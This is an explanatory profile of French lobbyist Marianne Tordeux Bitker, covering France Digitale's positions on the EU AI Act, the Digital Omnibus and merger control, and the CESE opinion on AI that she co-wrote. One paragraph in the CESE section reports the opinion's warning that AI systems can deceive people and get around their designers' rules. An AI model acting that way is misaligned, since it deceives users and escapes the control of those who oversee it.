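# Marianne Tordeux Bitker: career and policy work at France Digitale

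## Her career and the institutions she worked in

Marianne Tordeux Bitker is a French public affairs specialist and former lawyer. She became director of public affairs at France Digitale, a non-profit association that represents startups and venture investors to French and European Union institutions. The association named her to the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), where she sat until April 2026. The CESE is an advisory assembly of unions, employers and associations established by the French constitution.

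Her work matters to AI policy mostly because of its timing. She held the France Digitale post by April 2023, when EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The association worked on the Act for about three years, in Paris and Brussels, and returned to it when the EU began to revise the law. At the CESE, she co-wrote an opinion on AI that the assembly adopted in January 2025.

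### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023. That month, France Digitale and other startup and AI associations issued a joint statement, *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023), on how the law could protect users while still letting startups compete.

According to the legal practice guide *TMT 2025* (Hainsdorf, Liard and colleagues, 2025), the AI Act was adopted on 21 May 2024 and sorts AI systems into four classes by risk. It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk to safety, fundamental rights or human dignity. High-risk systems may be sold, but their makers must meet standards on data quality, transparency, accountability and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. All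 other systems carry few or no new duties. A startup's compliance costs therefore depend largely on its product's class. Software for screening job applications is high-risk, while a writing aid built on the same model generally is not.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. Developers must document these models and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A European AI Office within the Commission supervises these rules.

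In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify and delay parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. In a position dated 26 March 2026, France Digitale judged the proposal generally good for startups.

### Lawyer, lobbyist, council member

Her profile on the council's website, CESE's *Marianne Tordeux Bitker*, lists her profession as "Affaires publiques. Ex-avocate" (public affairs, former lawyer). Neither the CESE nor France Digitale gives her education, the firm where she practised or the year she joined the association.

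The earliest dated record of her as France Digitale's director of public affairs is CESE's *Marianne Tordeux-Bitker (France Digitale)* (2023), a hearing published on 5 April 2023. The council's committee on the economy and finance questioned her about business models in which companies sell the use of a product instead of the product itself. Her profile lists her as a member of that committee, which she may have joined before or after the hearing.

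A public affairs director follows draft laws, works out a position on them with the association's members, writes it up and presents it to ministers, officials and members of parliament. French law treats much of this as lobbying and requires organisations to declare it in a public register. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which keeps the register, counts arranging meetings and sharing expertise as lobbying when the aim is to persuade. According to HATVP (2024), organisations must declare which kinds of official they contacted, on whose behalf and how much they spent. HATVP's *Représentants d'intérêts* (2025) describes lobbying as a legitimate activity that helps public bodies make better-informed decisions. But because a lobbyist speaks for a client or a membership, a France Digitale position paper from her time there is good evidence of what the association wanted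 and much weaker evidence of her own views.

Her seat at the CESE gave her a different platform, an advisory council that cannot pass, amend or block laws and whose opinions neither the government nor Parliament has to follow. The government can ask for its view, and the council can also take up a subject on its own initiative, as it did with AI. CESE's *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général* (2025), the council's page on that opinion, shows the usual route of a text. A committee held hearings through the autumn of 2024, examined the draft in two readings and voted on it in December, and the full assembly voted in January. The rapporteurs, who draft an opinion and steer it to a vote, need support from groups with quite different interests, including trade unions, farmers, employers, environmental organisations and students.

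The CESE placed Tordeux Bitker in its category for social and territorial cohesion and community life. Although she came from a startup lobby, she joined the group Agir autrement pour l'innovation sociale et environnementale (roughly, "acting differently for social and environmental innovation") rather than the Entreprises group, which represents business. Her group was small, with six members taking part in the vote on the AI opinion, compared with 19 from Entreprises.

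She sat on the economy and finance committee and the temporary committee on AI, and was rapporteur of two texts. The first was the council's annual report on the state of France, dated 25 October 2023, which covered inequality, purchasing power, anxiety about the environment and a fair ecological transition. The second was the AI opinion of 14 January 2025, for which Éric Meyer of the Alternatives sociales et écologiques group was her co-rapporteur. Her profile also lists three statements she made on other texts: one on insecure work, one on paying for France's energy and climate strategy, and one on how insurers can cope with climate, cyber and pandemic risks.

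Her mandate ended on 25 April 2026. The council's term ran from 2021 to 2026, so she appears to have left because her term expired, not because she resigned. CESE now describes her as "Ancienne conseillère" (former member).

She has probably left France Digitale, though this is not certain. The most recent confirmation that she works there is a July 2026 copy of her CESE profile, which still gives her title at the association. This is weak evidence, because her mandate had ended about three months earlier and the CESE had little reason to keep a former member's job title up to date. France Digitale's staff page, *Who are we?*, listed 26 people on 13 May 2026, including the office manager, but not her. Melchior Bachelot led institutional relations in France, Clotilde Hocquard managed public and regulatory affairs, Edgar Berthelier worked on regulation and Ester Davanzo coordinated European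 affairs. Nobody had the title of director of public affairs. Staff pages can omit people, so her absence does not prove that she left, and the page does not show when she might have left or whether she has a new job.

### France Digitale

Entrepreneurs and investors, including the venture capitalist Marie Ekeland, founded France Digitale in 2012. The association says they did so partly because people generally misunderstood the economic and social potential of digital business. In its report on 2012–13, its first year, it listed lobbying French public institutions and the European Commission among its missions, and said it had sent six notes to the government and members of parliament. It then had 83 members, including 33 founding members (21 startups and 12 venture capital funds).

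France Digitale grew quickly. Its *Pacte productif*, a text from about 2019, puts the membership at 1,500. By October 2025 it counted 1,800 startups and 200 investment funds as members (France Digitale, 2025). All these figures are the association's own.

France Digitale's members elect a board of six entrepreneurs and six investors. The co-presidents are Frédéric Mazzella, who founded the car-sharing company BlaBlaCar, and Benoist Grossmann, from the investment firm Eurazeo, so each group holds one of the two posts. A treasurer, a general secretary and two outside experts are listed alongside the twelve. One of the experts, Yann Lechelle of the company :probabl., covers AI and sovereignty. The equal split matters when interpreting the association's positions because founders and funds do not always want the same thing, and a fund has to sell its stake at some point, whoever the buyer is.

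France Digitale gets at least some of its money from members and partners. Companies must be paid-up members to join its health task force, according to *France Digitale* on G_NIUS, the French government's health innovation site. Partners get visibility among the members in return for their support. On its partners' page, *To be our partner… but why?*, the association also thanks its "members of honour". They include senior figures from Rothschild & Co, EY and ArcelorMittal, as well as from Bpifrance and Caisse des Dépôts, two public financial institutions belonging to the state that France Digitale lobbies. The page gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much the association depends on any of them.

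France Digitale presents itself as independent. The Observatoire des multinationales, a French group critical of corporate influence, lists it in *Under the Influence* as "a French corporate lobby group in the digital sector". The two descriptions are compatible, because no single company owns the association and lobbying is a large part of its work. It has an entry in the EU's Transparency Register, and it says in *The best of our positions* that it belongs to three wider coalitions, Allied for Startups, the European Startup Network and the Coalition for App Fairness.

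### Whom does it speak for?

Members of the National Assembly pressed this point on 16 April 2026, when a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence questioned Maya Noël, then the association's director general, under oath. According to the transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026), Noël said that the association brought together more than 2,000 companies with head offices in France or elsewhere in Europe, and that its role was to defend French companies.

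The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, doubted that the association's members followed its calls for sovereignty. He recalled that during the debate on a French law to regulate the digital sector, some medical startups had dismissed the state's security certification for cloud services and insisted on using Amazon's cloud. He said he had checked and found that all of them were receiving free credits from Amazon. Noël replied that the association promoted the French cloud hosts among its members but could not force other members to buy services that did not meet their technical needs. In the association's annual survey, more than 70 percent of members describe themselves as dependent on American technology.

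Latombe then asked whether France Digitale had lobbied the finance ministry to soften the law's limits on cloud credits. Noël answered that the association condemned such credits as anticompetitive, and added that direct opposition is difficult for anyone in a position of dependence. Latombe asked again, this time about any paper or note sent to the ministry, and Noël said no.

When asked how many members were in financial trouble, Noël gave no figure and said only that the yearly failure rate was fairly high. She distinguished members that produce technology, such as the cloud company OVH, from those that use existing technology to build a service, such as the medical booking service Doctolib. Latombe suggested that France had financed too many service companies. Noël disagreed, arguing that these companies had created the pool of founders and investors that now makes it possible to fund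 technology producers such as the AI developer Mistral.

The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, challenged the association about its investor members. She asked why taxpayers should finance research in companies that will soon be sold, since venture funds want their money back within about ten years and the technology that the association wants the state to support takes longer. Noël acknowledged the tension and blamed a lack of European capital, which leaves American buyers as the ones able to take over. When Latombe proposed that companies repay public aid on being sold, Noël was willing to discuss conditions but warned that many companies sell because they are already struggling. This is a fair point about struggling companies, but it does not answer Chatelain's question about successful ones, and it suits the funds on the board.

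Noël gave these answers when Tordeux Bitker had probably already left or was about to leave, and they describe the association, not Tordeux Bitker's own views. Noël had led it since 2021, according to SuperNova's *Maya Noël*, so their time there overlapped for at least part of the AI Act negotiations.

Noël's tenure ended that autumn. Bettina Reveyron became director general on 5 October 2026, with Arthur Nègre, who had spent six years at the association, as deputy. FrenchWeb's *Allianz Direct, Doctolib, ArianeGroup* (2026) reports that Reveyron was previously director of social impact at Doctolib and, before that, secretary general of Impact AI. Reveyron told JDN (*France Digitale doit changer d'échelle*, 2026) that France Digitale had approached her, and that talks with Noël and the co-presidents over the summer had settled her appointment.

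## France Digitale's positions on AI and competition law

Tordeux Bitker is a named contact on France Digitale's 2025 submission on merger control. Her colleagues were the named contacts and public speakers on the AI Act, and the association's 2025 and 2026 AI papers name no one. As director of public affairs, she probably had a say in most of these positions, but nothing published shows how much of them she wrote or decided.

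### The AI Act negotiations

On 13 March 2023, three weeks before the earliest dated record of Tordeux Bitker as director, European startup and AI associations (2023) published four demands on the draft AI Act. The two contacts, European affairs manager Agata Hidalgo and AI regulation manager Thomas Barreau, worked at France Digitale.

The associations wanted a system to count as high-risk only if a company deployed it in a high-risk sector and for a high-risk use. They gave the example of the justice sector, where a search engine that helps lawyers find past decisions is much less risky than an assistant that suggests a prison sentence to a judge. They also asked for permanent regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and wanted the law to presume that a product complies once it has passed the tests. To avoid conflicts of interest, they wanted an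 independent committee to appoint the forum that would advise the new AI Office. They asked legislators not to write new provisions for every application that caught the public's attention. ChatGPT was then less than four months old, and they argued that the Commission's draft already covered generative AI.

In the joint statement of 20 June 2023, France Digitale and its allies welcomed the progress for startups and small companies in Parliament's version of the law, and repeated their outstanding requests to negotiators. They added that the law might become a landmark well beyond Europe.

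The final Act met the first demand in substance. It has no two-part test, but a company can escape most high-risk duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk. Hidalgo called this a fine victory in LJA Magazine's *IA Act* (2024), a round table with three lawyers, because earlier drafts had treated every application in education, law and recruitment as high-risk. The Act met the other demands less fully. Each member state must set up a sandbox, but passing through one does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission, not an independent committee, appoints the advisory forum. Parliament and the Council of member states also added a chapter on general-purpose models, nearly the opposite of what the associations had asked for.

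Hidalgo described the association's verdict after three years of lobbying as mixed, largely because of that chapter. She said thresholds based on computing power would not last. She also worried that the Commission could add criteria later, which left companies unable to tell whether the strictest rules would apply to them.

Her other complaint was about technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the people who write the standards decide much of what the law requires in practice. France Digitale had an employee working with the French and European standards bodies for two years, which Hidalgo said would be unthinkable for most small companies. She named Microsoft and Huawei as the best-represented groups. Julia Apostle, a partner at the law firm Orrick, was less worried, noting that most companies license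 AI instead of developing it and that the high-risk category is fairly narrow. This is less reassuring for a startup whose only product is a recruitment tool, since the Act generally classes such tools as high-risk.

### Simpler rules and the Digital Omnibus

By October 2025 the Commission was preparing to simplify its digital laws and had asked for evidence. France Digitale's *Digital Package and Omnibus* (2025) supported simplification provided it did not weaken the Digital Markets Act (DMA) or the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The association's stated reason was trust and fairness in the digital economy. Simplifying other rules while keeping the DMA strong also serves its members' interests. The DMA restrains the large platforms through which many startups reach their customers, whereas a duty to file an impact assessment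 takes up a startup's own staff time.

Most of France Digitale's complaints about the AI Act concerned its overlap with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act requires companies to prevent bias, which can involve collecting data on characteristics such as ethnicity, while the GDPR requires them to collect as little personal data as possible. The two laws also require separate, uncoordinated impact assessments. The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the standards explaining how to meet them were unfinished. France Digitale asked for practical guidance, standard templates, and publication of the standards well before the duties began.

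The paper also raised a problem with the Data Act, which makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. Many software startups sell multi-year subscriptions and use the predictable revenue to raise money. On one reading of the Act, customers could leave these contracts at short notice. France Digitale wanted the Commission to say whether fixed-term contracts were still allowed and how to calculate a penalty for leaving early.

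The November 2025 proposals covered the GDPR, cookie rules and the Data Act as well as AI, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). Parliament approved the AI part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as a separate law on 16 June 2026. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*).

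On 26 March 2026, France Digitale set out what it wanted from the final negotiations. Tordeux Bitker may already have left by then. The table compares the main points of that position with the adopted law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| What France Digitale wanted | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties to start on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Sets exactly these dates |
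| Official guidance, ideally six months before the duties start | Asks for support "in due time", with no six-month guarantee |
| Less paperwork for small and mid-sized companies | Introduces a simplified documentation form and lets more small companies use simplified quality management |
| EU-level sandboxes, with free and priority access for startups | Allows the AI Office to open one, with priority for startups, but only for some systems |
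| A broad right to use sensitive personal data to detect bias | Extends the right to more companies, but only where strictly necessary |
| No registration for systems that qualify for the high-risk exemption | Keeps registration, with a shorter form |
| No duty to develop staff's AI literacy | Keeps a softer duty, with no required level of knowledge |
| A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | Bans both from 2 December 2026 |

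France Digitale's clearest success was on fixed start dates for the high-risk duties. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the publication of standards and other support, and France Digitale objected that companies could not plan around a moving date. The outcome does not prove that its lobbying worked, because Parliament and the Council had already formed their own positions by late March, and the association was partly asking them to keep the parts of those positions it liked. Similarly, France Digitale endorsed the deepfake ban, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the Council and Parliament.

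France Digitale wanted an EU sandbox because 27 national schemes could each apply the rules differently, but narrow eligibility makes it less useful to startups. The AI Office can admit only the systems it supervises, which are those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of a very large platform or search engine. A startup that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model would normally have to use a national sandbox, which member states now have until August 2027 to open. The Commission will set common principles for national sandboxes, which should reduce the differences between countries.

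On bias, France Digitale argued that the Commission's draft already had enough safeguards and that startups needed flexibility to check their systems for bias. Legislators did extend the right to use sensitive data beyond the makers of high-risk systems. But a company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

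The Omnibus on AI also includes some of the October 2025 requests. A company can now reuse parts of its GDPR impact assessment in the one that the AI Act requires. The Omnibus amends neither the DMA nor the Digital Services Act, so this law, at least, meets the association's condition. It does not settle the questions about the Data Act, which belong to the other part of the package. It also leaves the compute threshold unchanged, which France Digitale had not asked to change in either paper.

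Whether the extra time will help depends on the standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes only give the EU more time. France Digitale was much more positive, calling the proposal "generally beneficial".

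### The case against weaker safeguards

Civil society groups, by contrast, worried that regulation would be too weak. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, urged them not to give in to the technology industry. She called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that companies had used for years to avoid accountability and binding rules (ANSA, 2023).

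Callamard was addressing governments and the industry in general, and did not name France Digitale. The association's position was also milder than the one she attacked. In March 2023 it had asked legislators to build on the obligations in the Commission's draft rather than asking for self-regulation. Still, it used the same contrast between regulation and innovation, and wanted fewer new rules for generative AI.

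The objection is strongest on registration. The exemption that Hidalgo welcomed lets a company decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, even if the system is used in a sensitive field such as recruitment. Outsiders can learn of this decision from the EU database. France Digitale wanted to keep the exemption but drop the database entry, which would have left the public with no easy way to spot a company that had wrongly exempted its system. Legislators kept registration because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They dropped the requirement for companies to summarise their reasons in the database, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

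France Digitale's October 2025 paper contains its best reply to Amnesty, though it was not written as one. The association argued that startups acting in good faith may break the law because they cannot follow it, and that rules protect no one if no one can follow them. This argument is persuasive for duplicate impact assessments and missing standards, but much less so for registration, since filling in a short form is not what makes the AI Act hard to follow.

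Parliament was similarly split. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, while several centre and right groups complained that the simplification did not go far enough.

### Small mergers

French merger control works by turnover. Companies must notify a deal to the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, if their sales exceed certain thresholds. A startup with valuable technology and few customers can therefore change hands without any review, and a dominant company could buy a young rival before it becomes a threat. In early 2025 the authority consulted on three ways to close this gap:

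1. **A call-in power.** The authority could order companies to notify a deal below the thresholds, before or after closing. Their combined turnover would have to exceed a set amount, the deal would have to be likely to harm competition significantly, and the authority would have to act within a time limit.
2. **Automatic notification for certain companies.** A company would have to notify its deals if a competition authority had previously blocked one of its mergers, attached conditions to one, or acted against it for abusing a dominant position. The same would apply to "gatekeepers", the large platforms covered by the DMA.
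3. **Review after the deal.** The authority would use the existing bans on cartels and abuse of dominance against a completed merger. This follows *Towercast*, a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice from March 2023.

France Digitale (2025) replied on 20 February and listed Tordeux Bitker and her colleague Clotilde Hocquard as contacts. It opposed all three options for startups, with a partial exception for gatekeepers.

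Its main argument is that if any acquisition, however small, could face a review, buyers might stay away or pay less, leaving investors with less to put into new startups. When a venture capital fund sells its stakes, it repays the pension funds, institutions and wealthy individuals behind it, who may then invest in the next fund. The association estimates that only about one startup in ten brings in the kind of return that keeps a fund going, so selling that one well matters a great deal. The three main ways to sell are a stock market listing, a sale to another investment fund, and a sale to another company. France Digitale said that too little money was available for the first two, which left sales to other companies.

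Startups also buy other companies. The submission says that buying a local company is "the only way" for a French startup to establish a lasting presence in another EU country, because employment, tax and company law differ so much between countries. That is probably an exaggeration, but acquisitions are certainly a quick way to gain staff, customers and local knowledge.

The association was most critical of reviewing deals after they were completed. *Towercast* concerned television broadcasting, a mature market with a few well-known companies, whereas startup markets change so quickly that they are hard to define. The association gave the example of OpenAI, whose lead in generative AI it said nobody could have predicted three years earlier. An authority looking back might conclude that a successful company had been dominant all along and punish it for an acquisition it made when it had a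 handful of employees.

Hindsight is a real problem when mergers are reviewed after the fact, but the OpenAI example also weakens France Digitale's argument. If nobody can predict a merger's effect on the day it happens, a review that day will miss some harmful deals, and only a later review could catch them. France Digitale wanted to limit later review to six months, which is too short for a purchase's effects on the market to become clear.

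The association also proposed conditions in case the authority went ahead. For review after the deal, it asked for a high standard of proof and an exemption for mergers completed before *Towercast*. For the call-in power, it suggested a worldwide turnover threshold of €5 billion, as in Italy. If the threshold were lower, it wanted each company to have to meet it separately, because a large buyer could exceed a combined threshold by itself, however small the startup it was buying. It also proposed giving the authority at most two months to call in a deal, and letting companies disclose a deal voluntarily in exchange for a promise not to reopen it later. It called automatic notification for companies with a past competition case "unacceptable", since a single blocked merger could oblige a company to report every later purchase.

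France Digitale did not object to gatekeepers' duty to notify acquisitions, but it insisted that startups must still be able to sell to them. This puts the association in an awkward position, because it wants the DMA to restrain the largest platforms as competitors and suppliers but also wants them as buyers. A founder who competes with Google may view such acquisitions quite differently from an investor hoping to sell to Google.

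### The European Innovation Act and the 28th regime

France Digitale (2025) returned to the merger argument eight months later, in its response to the Commission's planned European Innovation Act, a law to help innovative companies grow. It asked for merger rules that let startups combine across borders. It argued that large European companies often lack the money to buy startups and the habit of doing so, so few European buyers remain if startups cannot buy each other. This argument is stronger than the one about exits, because a merger between two small European companies is less likely to entrench a dominant company.

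The paper also supported the 28th regime, a proposed optional EU-wide company status alongside the 27 national ones. Expanding abroad is expensive. A co-founder of the recruitment company JobTeaser said it had to pay for a local contract, lawyer, accountant and branch to employ one person in a new country, then pay again to close the branches that failed. France Digitale wanted one office in each country to handle all the formalities. It also wanted common rules on stock options, which startups use to attract people they cannot afford to pay well. Employees would owe tax only when they sold their shares, not when they received or exercised the options. Each country would still set its own rate.

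The association wanted public buyers to weigh innovation, resilience and Europe's strategic autonomy as well as price, which would in practice favour European suppliers. It argued that a contract helps a young company more than a grant does, because contracts bring lasting revenue.

France Digitale was sceptical about the EU's spending priorities for AI. The Commission had announced €150 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, but only 11 percent of French AI startups named access to computing power as a difficulty, while more named recruitment and access to data. The association therefore asked for easier access to public and protected data. In a separate response on copyright, it defended the exception that lets AI developers train on protected works, and complained that rights holders' ability to opt out already restricts what European startups can use.

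## The CESE opinion on AI that she co-wrote

Tordeux Bitker's first text as a CESE rapporteur, the October 2023 report on the state of France, covered social and environmental issues, such as a fair ecological transition, that a startup lobby does not usually deal with. The report does not identify the passages she drafted or argued for. Her second text, the opinion on AI, came fifteen months later and made a fair transition a condition for harmonising business law across the EU.

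The council took up AI on its own initiative in mid-2024. It wanted to finish before the international AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In a press release, CESE (2025) presented the opinion as civil society's first contribution to the summit. The opinion makes 32 recommendations on topics including data centres, schools, hospitals and disability.

### Who made it

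Her co-rapporteur, Erik Meyer (some council pages spell it Éric), is a railway worker and a federal secretary of the union SUD-Rail. In an interview with Groupe ASE (2025), the newsletter of his group on the council, he said that employers, including the national rail company SNCF, often introduce AI without consulting the staff it affects. Before the work began, he had mostly associated AI with consumer tools such as ChatGPT. The work left him more worried about AI's use of electricity and water, and convinced that even efficient AI adds to the problem because people then use more of it. He thought it would be a mistake to refuse limits in the name of innovation, or to imagine that society could refuse AI altogether.

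The temporary committee on AI had 29 council members and recruited twelve citizens by lot, ten of whom were still on its list at the final vote. A contractor drew the names from a file of people who had already expressed interest in citizen consultations, then filled quotas for sex, age, region, occupation and education. The group was therefore varied but not a random sample of the public, and CESE acknowledges that so small a panel could not be representative. The citizens' attendance rate was 94 percent. They suggested witnesses, questioned them and could propose amendments, but their vote on the text was only advisory.

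The committee heard more than 40 people, some of them close to each rapporteur's field of work. They included Yann Lechelle, whom France Digitale lists as an expert alongside its board, and two employees of Doctolib. The committee also heard two officials of the tax workers' union Solidaires Finances Publiques and two members of La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group. The opinion takes its diagram of the AI industry and its figures on startups' use of AI from France Digitale, and much of its material on data centres in Marseille from La Quadrature du Net. These sources are probably the clearest sign of what each rapporteur contributed, though anyone on the committee could have suggested them.

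### The four conditions

Committee members disagreed about the basic approach. They considered urging France and the EU to catch up, tightening regulation, putting each new AI system through a trial period, and imposing a moratorium. Most thought a moratorium unrealistic, but others considered it essential because of the damage to the environment. The opinion argues for continuing on the grounds that Europe can protect its social and environmental values only if it has its own technology.

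The council proposed that public authorities, unions and employers examine AI models, systems and infrastructure in advance against four conditions: fundamental rights (including individual freedoms and equality), economic stakes, planetary limits and social progress. It also wanted people to be able to stop using an AI system after adopting it, and deployments to be reversible if they failed to meet agreed goals.

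*Emergence of artificial intelligence (AI) in society*, the official English summary (Meyer and Tordeux Bitker, 2025), calls the four conditions "inseparable". That does not settle what to do when they conflict, for example when a data centre would bring investment to a town that is short of water. Startups' interests enter the framework through the economic condition. Its concerns, jobs and European independence, are often reasons to deploy AI, whereas rights, planetary limits and social progress are mostly reasons to restrict it.

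The opinion is weaker on the risks of advanced AI. Its introduction warns that AI systems can deceive people or get around their designers' rules, and that their ability to evolve on their own makes them hard for humans to control. None of the 32 recommendations deals with these risks directly, although outside audits might help. The introduction also explains "alignment" as the fit between a user's request and the model's language. In AI safety, the word usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, which is a much harder problem. The introduction also states flatly that AI is not intelligent, citing a 2019 book by the philosopher Gaspard Koenig, published three years before ChatGPT was released.

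### Recommendations that startups would welcome

Four of the recommendations on European autonomy and competition resemble demands France Digitale has made, but the council attached conditions to some of them.

**European preference (no. 8).** The council wanted public buyers of digital goods and services to give priority to European suppliers. EU procurement rules date from 2014, and the council argued that the United States and China now openly favour their own companies. Buyers would also have to apply environmental and social criteria, which could mean more paperwork for small suppliers. The recommendation assumes that European companies are better placed to protect data and make their algorithms transparent. This is doubtful, since the council reports in the same opinion that no developer of generative AI, including the French company Mistral, discloses its training datasets.

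**Money for innovation (no. 9).** The council asked member states to put more money into breakthrough research in the EU budget that starts in 2028. It also wanted private investors, particularly institutions, to finance European innovation despite the risk. It compared the European Innovation Council's €1.4 billion with the more than €7 billion held by the American government agencies that fund high-risk research. The European Innovation Council takes about 240 days to process an application and accepts fewer than 8 percent of them. Venture capital funds, including those on France Digitale's board, would benefit directly from more institutional money.

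**Common business law (no. 10).** The council supported harmonising business law across the EU only as part of a fair transition, and without lowering existing social protection, workers' rights or environmental standards. The opinion introduces the 28th regime as one way to harmonise. A startup founder could sign this position because it makes expanding abroad simpler, and a trade unionist could sign it because it guarantees that companies cannot use the new status to escape French labour law.

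**Action against dominant firms (no. 11).** The council called on the EU's AI Office and the future French regulator to use competition law, notably the DMA, against abusive or dominant behaviour. It relied on a June 2024 opinion by the French competition authority, which found a high risk of anticompetitive practices in generative AI. The recommendation is legally imprecise, because EU law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, not dominance itself, and the European Commission as a whole enforces the DMA, not specifically its AI Office. It leaves out acquisitions of startups, the subject of the France Digitale submission five weeks later that named Tordeux Bitker as a contact.

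The opinion also makes an environmental argument for French AI. A single training run of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would emit about 93 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on French electricity, compared with 858 tonnes in India. The opinion concludes that France is a more sustainable place to develop AI. The comparison is fair, but it covers only the carbon from one training run, and the opinion itself stresses AI's use of water and metals and the growing demand for AI.

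### Recommendations a startup lobby would be unlikely to write alone

Recommendation 1 would strengthen transparency in EU law by requiring developers to explain clearly how their models reach decisions and to document where their data came from, how they collected it and what biases it may contain. The AI Office would also run regular, independent and public audits. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but an outside audit would be a much stronger check. The council did not say clearly which models the Office would audit, or whether "public" means that a public body conducts the audits or that the results are published.

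France Digitale would have struggled to propose this, given how much it disliked the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Some of its members might still benefit, because a startup that builds on another company's model needs good information about that model to fix problems and meet its own legal duties. The burden would fall more heavily on the few European startups that train large models themselves.

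In Recommendation 14, the council asked unions and employers' organisations to negotiate a national agreement on AI at work. Industries and individual companies would then negotiate the details, including how to involve workers in designing the systems they will use. The council wanted the same kind of dialogue in the public sector. This would address Meyer's main complaint about SNCF, that management had settled everything before unions had a say. Startups could face another set of negotiated rules, and possibly slower sales if their customers had to consult staff before buying.

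Other proposals go further from the usual startup agenda:

- Companies would carry out impact studies, and involve employees or their representatives, before adopting an AI system (no. 13).
- The state would set a specific path for cutting AI's carbon emissions (no. 6).
- A "frugal AI" label would require proof that no less resource-intensive solution could do the job (no. 7).
- The law would guarantee a right to use public services without digital tools (no. 23).

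One of the council's labour proposals would extend staff representatives' training leave to cover AI, but only in companies with at least 300 employees, which would exempt most startups.

In its *Déclaration du groupe Alternatives sociales et écologiques* (CESE, 2025), Meyer's group described the opinion as the result of intense negotiation and compromise. The opinion therefore shows what Tordeux Bitker was willing to sign and defend, not what she would have written alone. Recommendation 9 is probably close to her professional position. Recommendation 1 is harder to interpret, especially as she later called for a pause in new regulation. She may have believed in outside audits, or accepted them in return for European preference and more investment. The published text does not show which, because it does not record who proposed or resisted each recommendation.

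### The vote

The council adopted the opinion on 14 January 2025 with 102 votes in favour, 10 against and 22 abstentions, according to the ballot record in CESE's *Assemblée plénière* (2025). The council's press release and a news page from the same day give 99 votes in favour. The figure of 102 is almost certainly right, because the votes listed for each group add up to 134, the sum of 102, 10 and 22.

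The business members backed the text. The ballot record does not label its columns, but the CGT, one of France's largest union confederations, says its members, who cast ten votes, abstained. That leaves too few abstentions to include the Entreprises group's 19 votes, which must therefore have been in favour. Meyer's group also voted for the text, but complained that the committee had too little time and could not explore some subjects properly.

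Tordeux Bitker's group described AI as something France had to accept. In its *Déclaration du groupe Agir autrement pour l'innovation sociale et environnementale* (CESE, 2025), the group said AI would spread across the planet "with or without us", while acknowledging risks to the environment, jobs, rights and strategic independence. The union confederation CFTC voted for the opinion because it supported more transparent algorithms, more diverse AI teams and a role for unions and employers, but warned against adopting AI merely to stay in the industrial race. The union CGT-FO also endorsed the conclusions, according to CESE's *Déclaration du groupe CGT-FO* (2025).

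The CGT explained its abstention in CESE's *Déclaration du groupe CGT* (2025). It thought the opinion had absorbed the philosophy of the union's proposals, but that there was no real will to apply them in companies. It gave the example of the tax administration, which it said had introduced AI without consulting staff and made working conditions worse. It also regretted that the council had shaped the final text largely to give the summit a civic endorsement, despite strong calls in the committee for a moratorium. Its speaker, Fabienne Tatot, had co-written the council's earlier opinion on AI and the environment and drafted the contribution on women's rights annexed to this one.

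The charge about the summit is partly convincing. The council worked to the summit's timetable, and Meyer's group, which supported the text, agreed that the time was too short. But the opinion also records the dispute over a moratorium and the minority's reason for wanting one, which a text meant only as an endorsement could have left out.

The ten votes against very probably came from the Environnement et Nature group, which split ten to four. Its objection was probably environmental, since the members who favoured a moratorium pointed to planetary limits and the CGT said it fully shared the group's declaration. If so, the chapter on AI's environmental footprint was not enough to win the group over. According to that chapter, a single data centre in Paris uses as much water each year as more than 6,000 residents, and France's official forecasts may underestimate data centres' electricity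 use. The council still chose to set conditions on growth rather than stop it.

### How she presented it

CESE's *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet pour l'action* (2025) quotes Tordeux Bitker as saying on the day of the vote that the council considered AI "a political object" that would affect democratic life and amplify existing biases. The opinion also uses the phrase, to mean that AI is not neutral because it results from human choices, such as which data to use and what to optimise. She was therefore stating the council's position, and the quotation is limited evidence of her own views.

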